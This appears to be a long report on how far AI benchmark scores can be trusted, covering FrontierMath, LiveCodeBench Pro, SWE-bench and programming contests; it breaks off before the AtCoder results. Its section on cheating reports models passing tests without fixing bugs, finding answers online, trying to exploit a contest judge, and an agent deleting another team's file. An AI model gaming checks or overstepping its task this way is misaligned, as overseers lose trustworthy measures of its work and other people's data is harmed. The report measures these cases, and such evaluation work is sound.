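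There is better evidence that the model itself had changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, had tested o3 before its release. It said the public o3 was "a different model", tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the foundation found the released model significantly worse on its tests. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou confirmed that the company had optimised the released version for speed and real-world use, and said this could cause "disparities" on benchmarks.

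Test-time compute probably contributed as well, since Chen mentioned it when he announced the score. Epoch AI now stops a model at 1,000,000 tokens per problem and requires an answer once the model has used 660,000. It raised its token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out, which implies a limit of roughly 100,000 tokens when it first tested o3. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap came from the budget and how much from the model, because OpenAI tested the December version under its own settings and released a different one.

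o3 has since acquired a third score. Epoch AI's *o3* page now lists 33%, apparently for a corrected version of the original three tiers. This doesn't vindicate the 25%, because both the problems and the token budget have changed.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this until after the o3 announcement. In January, Fortune (2025) described the affair as a benchmarking scandal. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems and has their statements and solutions. At the time, Epoch AI was still preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the statements.

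Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI admitted that it had communicated poorly and said the contract would have let it tell contributors that an AI company was paying. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu also said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Outsiders can't check whether a company has kept such an agreement. Even a company that keeps it could use the problems to choose between versions of a model or a harness, which can raise a score without training on the solutions.

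However, access to the problems doesn't explain the difference between 25% and 10%, because OpenAI could also see most of the problems in Epoch AI's test. Access matters more when comparing OpenAI's models with those of other developers, who had no such access.

Results from later models provide some evidence on whether OpenAI's access helped. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and made two of them public. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the other 48. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, including five of the 20 whose solutions OpenAI didn't have. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. The difference isn't statistically significant, and the hidden problems may be easier. But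 if OpenAI had trained on the solutions, we would expect the opposite pattern. This is mild evidence in OpenAI's favour, but it concerns models released well after o3.

### FrontierMath scores in late 2026

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The review began after OpenAI found more mistakes than expected in its own tests, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked.

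The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes changes to 42% of the benchmark, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models, while the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on Tier 4. Scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable, so a chart that mixes them would show gains that come partly from corrections to the test.

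OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September, reports a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. Within days, Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. The best Tier 4 score on Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page is now 100%.

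The dispute over o3's 25% therefore has little bearing on what models can do today. It still matters for judging announcements, because developers continue to report the best of several settings. According to a note in the Astra announcement, its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

Epoch AI has since introduced a harder test with a fixed budget, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom). It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Every model gets the same problems and $300 per problem, which makes the models easier to compare but doesn't show what a developer could achieve by spending far more. Astra scored highest of the five models tested, solving two problems (3%).

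### Random variation on small mathematics tests

Before FrontierMath, developers often compared reasoning models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest. The 2024 edition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation of its score between runs is sqrt(0.5 × 0.5/30), or about 9 points. In that case, a 9-point gain from a new training method could be luck.

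In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found that scores on small mathematics tests are highly sensitive to the random seed, sampling settings, prompt format, and even the hardware and software that run the model. When they re-evaluated published training methods under the same conditions, many gains from reinforcement learning were much smaller than the original papers had reported.

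Repeated sampling removes part of this noise, but it can't correct for a badly chosen prompt. DeepSeek drew 64 answers per AIME problem for R1, which would reduce the standard deviation in the example above from 9 points to about 1.

Two runs can also get the same score by solving different problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 Tier 4 problems in Epoch AI's harness and six in the ChatGPT web application, where it had web search, but only four of the problems were the same. Someone who saw only the two 13% scores might conclude that the settings made no difference.

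Most published scores can be reproduced more closely than R1's and o3's. Epoch AI reran models on GPQA and found that most of its results agreed closely with the developers' own scores. GPQA is easier to repeat than a Codeforces simulation or FrontierMath because a model only has to choose one of four options. A Codeforces simulation requires the tester to choose contests, tests, attempts and submission order, and FrontierMath requires a harness that runs code.

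### Settings that a report needs to state

Zheng and colleagues recommend a standard procedure with a fixed submission order, a fixed choice of contests and several runs. For benchmarks more generally, someone who wants to repeat a result needs to know:

- the exact version of the model, its reasoning level and its sampling settings
- the version of the benchmark, which problems the testers used and which they left out
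- the prompt, the harness and the tools
- the limits on tokens, time and money
- the number of answers per problem, and how the harness selected and ordered them
- the number of complete runs and the spread of their scores
- the tests or verifier, and how the testers checked them
- how they counted requests that failed for technical reasons
- who paid for the benchmark, and who had the problems and solutions beforehand

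For a contest rating, the list also includes the dates and divisions of the contests, the rule for speed and the formula that turns a rank into a rating. Omissions can be legitimate if the report explains them. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, for example, OpenAI says it excluded one contest because an interactive problem in it was inconvenient to grade.

Technical failures can change a score substantially. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors or timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21 of 290 problems in the same way on the easier tiers, where it scored 10%. Epoch AI publishes these counts with its prompt, code and a log of changes, so readers can judge how far the failures might have lowered each score.

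The harness can matter even more. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle-like games, with a powerful harness and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. That gap is more than twice the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores.

Forlini also found that OpenAI changed several scores within hours of the Astra announcement. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the score listed for Claude Fable 5.1, a competitor's model, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. These scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. The announcement now gives 87.8% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it made the changes to give its best estimate of each model's performance.

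Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that the accompanying technical document didn't state how many questions OpenAI's internal hallucination test contains. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are normal because developers are often still adjusting the model and the test settings just before launch. He wants companies that revise a score to state what changed in the test.

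## LiveCodeBench Pro: programming problems the model may have seen

LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark from June 2025, collects problems while programming contests are still under way to guard against models having seen them in training. Repeating a test under identical settings can't reveal such exposure, because a model that has seen the problems will do just as well each time. In June 2025, the best model solved 53% of the benchmark's medium problems and none of the hard ones, although developers were already reporting ratings in the top 0.1% of Codeforces users. In September 2026, NVIDIA researchers measured an overall score of 83.8% for GLM-5.2, an open model. Better models explain some of that rise, but leaks and specialised training can also raise scores.

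### How test problems reach a model

Contest sites usually leave their problems online, and contestants soon post solutions and explanations. Developers who gather training text from the web will collect some of this material unless they take care to exclude it. Published solutions make a test less reliable, because a model that has seen one can reproduce it without solving the problem. Having seen only the problem text gives a model a small advantage at most.

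Near copies are harder to exclude. The same problem may appear in translation, on another site or with a different story around it, and a filter that searches for the original wording will miss it.

A model with internet access can also find the answer during the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) notes that this can happen even with problems published after the model's release, which can't have been in its training data. When CAISI searched its own test records in 2025, it confirmed three cases of GPT-5 finding the answer online and one of o3 doing so, on a set of 40 security puzzles. In other tests, the answer was in a file that came with the task.

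The effect of a leak on the total depends on how much leaked and how well the model would have done anyway. Suppose that a share s of the problems leaked, that the model solves those with probability a, and that it solves unfamiliar problems with probability p. Its expected score is

p + s(a − p).

If a fifth of the problems leaked and a model solves 95% of those but only 50% of the others, it scores 59% instead of 50%. A model that solves 95% of the leaked problems and 90% of the others gains only one point.

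Practice on other problems is legitimate, and human contestants do a lot of it. *LiveCodeBench Pro* describes a problem with two strings of zeros and ones, where the solver must change as few digits as possible in one so that it appears inside the other. A contestant who knows how to count mismatches with a fast Fourier transform, a standard mathematical technique, can solve it quickly. Someone who learned the technique from other problems can reuse it, but a model that has only memorized the program for this problem may fail when a detail changes. Practice is hard to distinguish from memorization when a training problem differs from the test problem only in its names and numbers.

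### Looking for signs of a leak

The simplest check is to compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. In March 2023 the software engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved 10 out of 10 easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of 10 recent ones. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the twenty problems, the chance of all ten being in the older set would have been about 1 in 185,000.

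The original LiveCodeBench (2024) made this kind of comparison routine by recording each problem's release date, so that testers can use only problems published after a model's cutoff. Its creators, Jain, Han and colleagues, found that a DeepSeek coding model did considerably worse on problems from September 2023 onwards, and GPT-4o on problems from November 2023 onwards. Each date was close to the end of that model's training data. The drops occurred mainly on problems from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview questions, and scores on problems from other sites were steadier.

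Such a drop can also occur because the newer problems are harder. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reports that over recent contests o4-mini-high (OpenAI's o4-mini set to high reasoning) fell from a peak rating above 2300 to around 1900, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost nearly 600 points and ended around 1400. o3-mini also fell sharply, although OpenAI gives its knowledge cutoff as September 2023. The benchmark's team suggests that contest organisers had begun to choose problems that exploit current models' weaknesses, to limit cheating by contestants who use them. Contest styles may also have changed.

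A rating adjusts for how hard problems are for people, so a contest that is harder for everyone shouldn't lower a model's rating. A contest whose problems are especially hard for models still could.

Testers who work with percentages can subtract the change in human results on the same problems:

(M_old − M_new) − (H_old − H_new)

Here M is the model's success rate and H is the human success rate. If the model falls from 70% to 40% while people fall from 50% to 35%, harder problems may explain 15 of the model's 30 points, and the other 15 need a different explanation. This assumes that added difficulty lowers both rates by the same number of points. Comparing models with different cutoffs avoids that assumption. If each model's score falls at its own cutoff, a general increase in difficulty is an unlikely cause. LiveCodeBench's evidence is therefore stronger than a single drop would be, because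 the scores of DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o fall at different dates.

Developers can also search their training data for the test questions. For GPT-4, OpenAI took three random 50-character strings from each question and looked for exact matches. This catches direct copies but misses reworded or translated ones, and common phrases can cause false matches. Outsiders can't run the search unless the developer publishes its training data.

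Researchers can test whether a model has memorized a benchmark without seeing its training data by writing new problems that closely match the old ones. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, about 1,200 school arithmetic problems designed to match the style and difficulty of an older public set, GSM8k. They compared the two sets on measures such as the number of solution steps and the success rate of human solvers. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that memorization explained part of the difference. Even the models with the largest drops solved many of the new problems, so they had also learned some arithmetic.

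Comparing a model's scores on original and rewritten problems can show whether it remembered the originals only if both versions are equally hard. *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses language models to rewrite LiveCodeBench problems and then selects for difficulty. Its set of 91 problems combines 64 rewritten ones with 27 difficult originals. GPT-5.5 solved 62.6% of them and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 27.5%. These scores help distinguish strong models, but they can't be used to measure how much the models remembered, because the rewriting was meant to make the problems harder.

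The top models now score almost the same on the original LiveCodeBench. On September 1, Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench leaderboard* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.5% and the next two models within about a point of it. Vals AI has archived the benchmark, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among legacy evaluations.

### Collecting problems during the contest

LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from Codeforces and from contests for school and university students, including the ICPC and the IOI. Its team copies each problem as it appears, before anyone has posted a correct solution or a hint. The team leaves out LeetCode, whose problems it considers easier and more prone to leaks. The first release had 584 problems from before April 25, 2025.

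The difficulty tiers follow Codeforces' problem ratings. Problems rated up to 2000 are easy, those above 2000 and up to 3000 are medium, and anything higher is hard. Each model wrote one C++ program per problem, with no tools:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 1777 |
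| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 1442 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.9% | 0% | 0% | 889 |

Every percentage for the easy and medium tiers corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 71, so the scores probably come from 71 problems in each tier rather than from all 584. If so, the standard error of o4-mini-high's medium score is about 6 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 65%.

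The zeros in the hard column, which attracted attention, add little information beyond the ratings. By the Elo formula, a person rated 2116, the same as o4-mini-high, has about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. The zeros show that o4-mini-high was far below the best human contestants, but not that it was worse at hard problems than a person with the same rating.

The medium score is more surprising. Someone rated 2116 should solve about 10% of problems rated 2500, yet o4-mini-high solved more than half of the medium problems, which are rated up to 3000. Mistakes on easy problems probably held its rating down. Some of these mistakes may have had little to do with reasoning, because the model wrote unusually many programs that didn't compile and couldn't run its code to correct them.

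OpenAI had reported a much higher rating for o4-mini, 2719, with a terminal and several attempts. The LiveCodeBench Pro team found that the model's rating at the medium reasoning setting rose from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten, and conjectured that tools explained most of the remaining gap of about 400 points. Tools let a model test its program on the sample inputs, or compare its output with that of a slow but reliable program on small cases. But with a single attempt, the model's rating was 323 points higher at the high reasoning setting than at the medium one, so longer reasoning may also explain much of the gap.

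### What medallists found in the failed programs

Medallists from programming olympiads labelled the problems by the kind of thinking they require. Knowledge-heavy problems depend on knowing a standard technique, logic-heavy ones on working through a long derivation, and observation-heavy ones on noticing something that makes the rest easy. In one observation-heavy problem, two players take turns painting over coloured cells. The solver can work out the winner for short rows by brute force, notice that the pattern repeats every 34 cells, and then write the program in fewer than twenty lines.

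Models did best on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy problems. On several observation-heavy types, such as game theory and greedy algorithms (which always take the best-looking next step), most ratings fell below 1500. According to the team, standard code appears word for word in training data. Using it is a legitimate skill, but a contest with many problems that this code helps solve will favour models over people who are better at finding new ideas.

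Pass rates can rank a model's skills in the opposite order from ratings that adjust for difficulty. o4-mini-high solved 75% of problems that use "two pointers", a simple way of scanning a list, and only 37% of those that use segment trees, a more complicated data structure. But the segment-tree problems were harder by more than 850 rating points on average. After adjusting for difficulty, the team rated the model 1923 on two-pointer problems and 2495 on segment-tree problems.

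The medallists also examined, line by line, 125 failed programs by o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in its implementation. They also failed the sample inputs printed with the problem 45 more times, partly because people can run the samples before they submit and o3-mini could not. The difference in algorithm errors is better evidence of a weakness in finding solutions. The study looked only at failed programs, so it compares the kinds of mistakes and not how often each side made them.

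### From 53% to 83.8%

The September 2026 figure comes from Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. They tested several models in the same harness, with one program per problem, and averaged the results over eight runs. GLM-5.2 solved 83.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 78.2% and gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model from 2025, 66.4%.

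An overall score isn't comparable with a score on medium problems alone. If the easy and medium tiers had 71 problems each, o4-mini-high scored 68% on the two combined in 2025. A rise from 68% to 83.8% is much smaller than a rise from 53%, its score on medium problems, although the later test may have used a different mix of problems. Yang and colleagues, for example, used only the easy and medium problems from two periods of 2025, with 166 and 167 problems.

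The mix of difficulties also determines what we can infer about hard problems from the 83.8% score. If half the problems were easy and half were medium, a model that solved 97% of the easy ones would need to solve about 71% of the medium ones to score 83.8%. If a tenth of the problems were hard and the model solved none of them, it would need to solve 93% of the rest.

Results from tests that used different methods make it very unlikely that the best models today would still score zero on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems. Google's rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, if accurate, implies about a 93% chance of solving a problem rated 3000. Google Research's multi-agent harness solved nearly all of a set of 222 Codeforces problems, though it used far more computation than generating a single answer would.

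LiveCodeBench Pro's protection against leaks also expires. A problem copied during a contest in early 2025 was new to every model with an earlier cutoff, but by 2026 its solutions had been online for a year or more. Ficek and colleagues kept the benchmark out of their own models' training data, but they had no control over the data used to train GLM-5.2. Its 83.8% therefore counts as a test on new problems only for those published after its training data ended. Comparing its scores on old and new problems would be more informative than the total.

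### NVIDIA's small model and specialised training

Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA also showed how much training on programming problems can raise a benchmark score. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model, initially solved 17.6% of LiveCodeBench Pro. They collected 22,000 problems from about twenty years of contests and from programming sites, and had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write 1.2 million worked solutions. Training Nano to imitate these solutions, in three passes through the collection, raised its score to 70.7%. Reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems, with a reward for each fully correct program, then raised it only to 71.6%.

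The team had removed all LiveCodeBench Pro problems and their duplicates from the training data, so direct copying is unlikely to explain a 54-point gain. Scores also rose on two other contest sets that the team had removed in the same way, from 16.9% to 51.0% on one and from 21.7% to 48.5% on the other.

Some indirect leakage is still possible. How well removing duplicates prevents it depends on how similar two problems must be to count as the same. The test problems may also have been in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's training data, in which case its worked solutions to similar problems could pass on ideas from them. Neither kind of leakage seems likely to account for most of a gain this large.

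The gain is good evidence that Nano became better at contest problems, but much weaker evidence that it became better at reasoning in general. Imitation produced 53 of the 54 points and brought Nano to about the same score as the model it imitated, which solved 69.5%. Nano may have learned standard techniques, when to apply them and how to work through a long solution. Some of this knowledge could help with a mathematics problem or a Blocksworld plan, but a contest score can't show whether it does. Testers would have to give Nano unrelated tasks before and after training. Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

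NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra gained far less from similar training. A single pass through about 478,000 worked solutions raised its score from 72.6% to 74.5%. Before that training, it was only one point ahead of the specialised Nano. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that the models were equally capable, although Nano had reached its score through intensive practice for this kind of test. That difference matters a great deal to anyone who uses the score to predict how a model will do on other work, though not to someone who just wants a cheap model to solve contest problems.

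### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

Contests produce new problems every week, but benchmarks built from old software faults can't be renewed in the same way. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI created it in 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and discarded those they judged flawed. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

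In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, usually tests that required a particular implementation or features that the description didn't mention.

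That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time.

Some models nevertheless passed tests that they should almost never have passed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible, which account for about 6 percentage points of its score. In one task, the tests required a setting that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. A programmer might also know the setting, since the project had published it. But the model was supposed to repair the older version from the description, so its success is weak evidence that it could repair an unfamiliar program.

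To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the official repair and change its approach after each reply. A separate model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much of the answer. All three models reproduced official repairs or details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID.

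This is strong evidence of exposure, because nobody could guess such details. It doesn't show how many points the exposure added to any model's score, though OpenAI reports that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it. A model that fails to reproduce a repair may still have seen it. OpenAI competes with the other two developers, but its examples include one of its own models.

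OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination there. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If models could never pass broken tasks, the highest possible score would have been about 70%, so the top models must have passed many of them. Perhaps weak tests accepted incomplete work, or the models had already learned requirements that the task descriptions left out.

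*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up version from October with 642 tasks, was saturated from the start. Frontier models solved about 99% of the tasks, and the best system failed only four. Scores on 51 harder tasks ranged from 52.9% to 98.0% but still didn't separate the top four systems. Public tasks can also still enter training data, even after their tests are repaired.

### Scores gained by cheating

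A model can also pass a test without having seen the answer or done the work, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring or reaching the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Developers call this reward hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but would clearly not have fixed the bug, which added about one percentage point to its score. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. CAISI used a language model to search the records and had people confirm each success, so it may have missed some cases.

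Contest problems give a model fewer opportunities to exploit the judging system when it only submits a program, but the risk remains. LiveCodeBench Pro reports that o3-mini-high sometimes tried to do this instead of solving the problem when its program exchanged messages with the judge.

The security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються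 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each scenario contributes 4 percentage points to the average, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2. Small differences near the top of the table may well depend on one or two scenarios, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for that.

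These cheating rates can't be used to correct scores on other benchmarks. Halving the programming score of a model that cheats in half of Gray Swan's runs would be wrong, because opportunities to cheat differ between tests and many attempts fail. The rates do indicate which models' successes most need checking. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

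## AtCoder, ICPC and IOI: models in contests against people

Live contests protect well against leaked problems, because the problems are new to both the models and the people. In 2024, OpenAI entered a system in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, and it did about as well as the median contestant. In July 2026, another OpenAI system won both world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. A month later, a system from NVIDIA outscored every contestant on the problems of that year's IOI.

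The developers report that they kept to the contests' limits on time and submissions. But organisers set those limits for people, who write one program at a time, and a system that can write a thousand at once can do much more in the same five hours.

### Three kinds of contest

At the IOI, each contestant works alone on six problems, three a day for two days, with five hours each day. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. A subtask may involve only small inputs, for example, so that a slow program can earn part of the credit. Contestants keep their best score on each subtask, so if one program solves only a subtask worth 20 points and another solves only a different subtask worth 30, the contestant gets 50.

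Failed submissions carry no penalty, but IOI 2025's *Contest Rules* allow only 50 submissions per problem, and at most one a minute until the last 15 minutes of the day. About a twelfth of the contestants win gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze, so about half win a medal.

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. A program earns credit only if it passes every test, and the team that solves the most problems wins. Ties go to the team with the lowest total time, which adds up the minutes from the start of the contest to each correct solution, plus 20 minutes for each earlier failure on that problem. The top four teams get gold medals.

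AtCoder has two divisions. In the algorithm division, programs must find exact answers, and harder problems are worth more points. Each contest in the heuristic division sets a single problem for which nobody can compute the best answer, so entrants compete to find a good one. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes a 2021 problem in which a program had to choose 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plan as short a route as it could for them. There are about 10^200 possibilities.

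The rules of the heuristic final also discourage entrants from tuning a program to the test inputs. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, entrants must wait five minutes between submissions and see only a provisional ranking during the contest. AtCoder then decides the final ranking by running each entrant's last program on new inputs.

### IOI 2024: the same programs, two very different scores

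OpenAI's entry in the 2024 IOI was o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for the contest. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, and the harness could choose at most 50 per problem to submit.

To choose which programs to submit, the harness ran them on 256 random inputs that the model had helped to generate. It put programs that gave the same output on every input into one cluster, since they probably used equivalent methods. It then ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function and the results of some tests, and submitted the best program from the top cluster. Each submission lowered its cluster's rank, so the harness moved on to other methods instead of repeating a mistake.

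The system scored 213 points out of 600, in the 49th percentile and just short of a bronze medal. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* also reports what other ways of submitting would have scored on the same problems:

| System and submissions per problem | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-ioi, 50 chosen at random | 156 |
| o1-ioi, 50 chosen by the harness | 213 |
| o1-ioi, 10,000 | 362.14 |
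| o3, 50 (tested after the contest) | 395.64 |

The gold threshold was about 360. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the same model would have won gold instead of no medal, so its programs included many good solutions that the harness did not select. No contestant could have submitted that many, because 10,000 submissions at one a minute would take almost a week for a single problem.

o3 reached gold with the normal limit and a much simpler harness. It wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and the harness submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. While answering, o3 often wrote a slow but reliable program of its own accord and compared its results with those of its faster one.

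OpenAI found no sign that the problems had leaked into o3's training data, which ended before the contest. But testing a model after a contest gives weaker evidence than entering it live, because the developer already knows the problems and can adjust the system or repeat the run before publishing.

### AtCoder's heuristic contests in 2025

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, entered two ordinary AtCoder heuristic contests in 2025 with the site's permission. Its agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, came 154th in the first and 21st in the second, against more than 1,000 people each time. Sakana AI attributes these results partly to the number of attempts the agent could make. In four hours, a person might revise a program a dozen times, while the agent could make about 100 revisions and generate hundreds or thousands of candidates. The agent did worse in two-week contests, where people have more time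 to experiment.

OpenAI's model took second place in that year's ten-hour heuristic world final. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, won with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*. The model had led for most of the contest. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the model worked without human help throughout.

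An AI first won a regular heuristic contest in December. Sakana AI reports that its agent, now using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, beat 804 people in four hours. The agent called the models 4,773 times and cost about $1,300 to run. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models and was stunned by the result. He still thought people showed better judgement in one part of the solution, but said the agent's enormous number of trials gave it an advantage over them.

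The agent's rating over all its contests was 2592, equivalent to only 66th place among active users. An entrant can win a contest without being the best on average, so a single win is weak evidence of how the agent would do in the next contest.

### IOI and ICPC in 2025

At IOI 2025, OpenAI entered an online track for AI systems under the usual limits of five hours a day and 50 submissions per problem. Its system would have placed sixth among the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*. This time OpenAI combined several general models rather than training one specially for the contest.

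An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, later reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes GenCluster, a harness that uses the model to generate many programs, groups them by behaviour and submits the best-ranked ones. Other researchers can check this result more easily than OpenAI's because anyone can download the model.

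At the ICPC World Finals in Baku in September 2025, 139 teams competed on 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the same PDF of the problems as the teams, and that an official ICPC judge evaluated its programs alongside theirs.

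The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems, according to the standings on CPHOF, a website that records contest results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports a total time of 677 minutes, which would have put it second. The two teams that also solved 10 took 1,116 and 1,425 minutes.

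Gemini was much faster than the winning team but solved fewer problems. It finished eight within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, but none after that. One of its ten was Problem C, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, which no team solved. St. Petersburg solved the other 11, including both that Gemini missed, so people and models evidently found different problems hard.

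There is no equivalent result for 2026 because the ICPC has postponed its finals. The Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates as November 15–20, 2026, but the ICPC now lists April 4–9, 2027.

### Both AtCoder finals in July 2026

OpenAI's system easily won the two-day 2026 heuristic final, although the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but he stressed how uncertain the estimate was (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). A year earlier, Sakana AI's agent had been weak in longer contests.

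The algorithm final followed the next day, with seven hours for five problems. A year before, OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter this division. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the value of each problem, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* gives the results:

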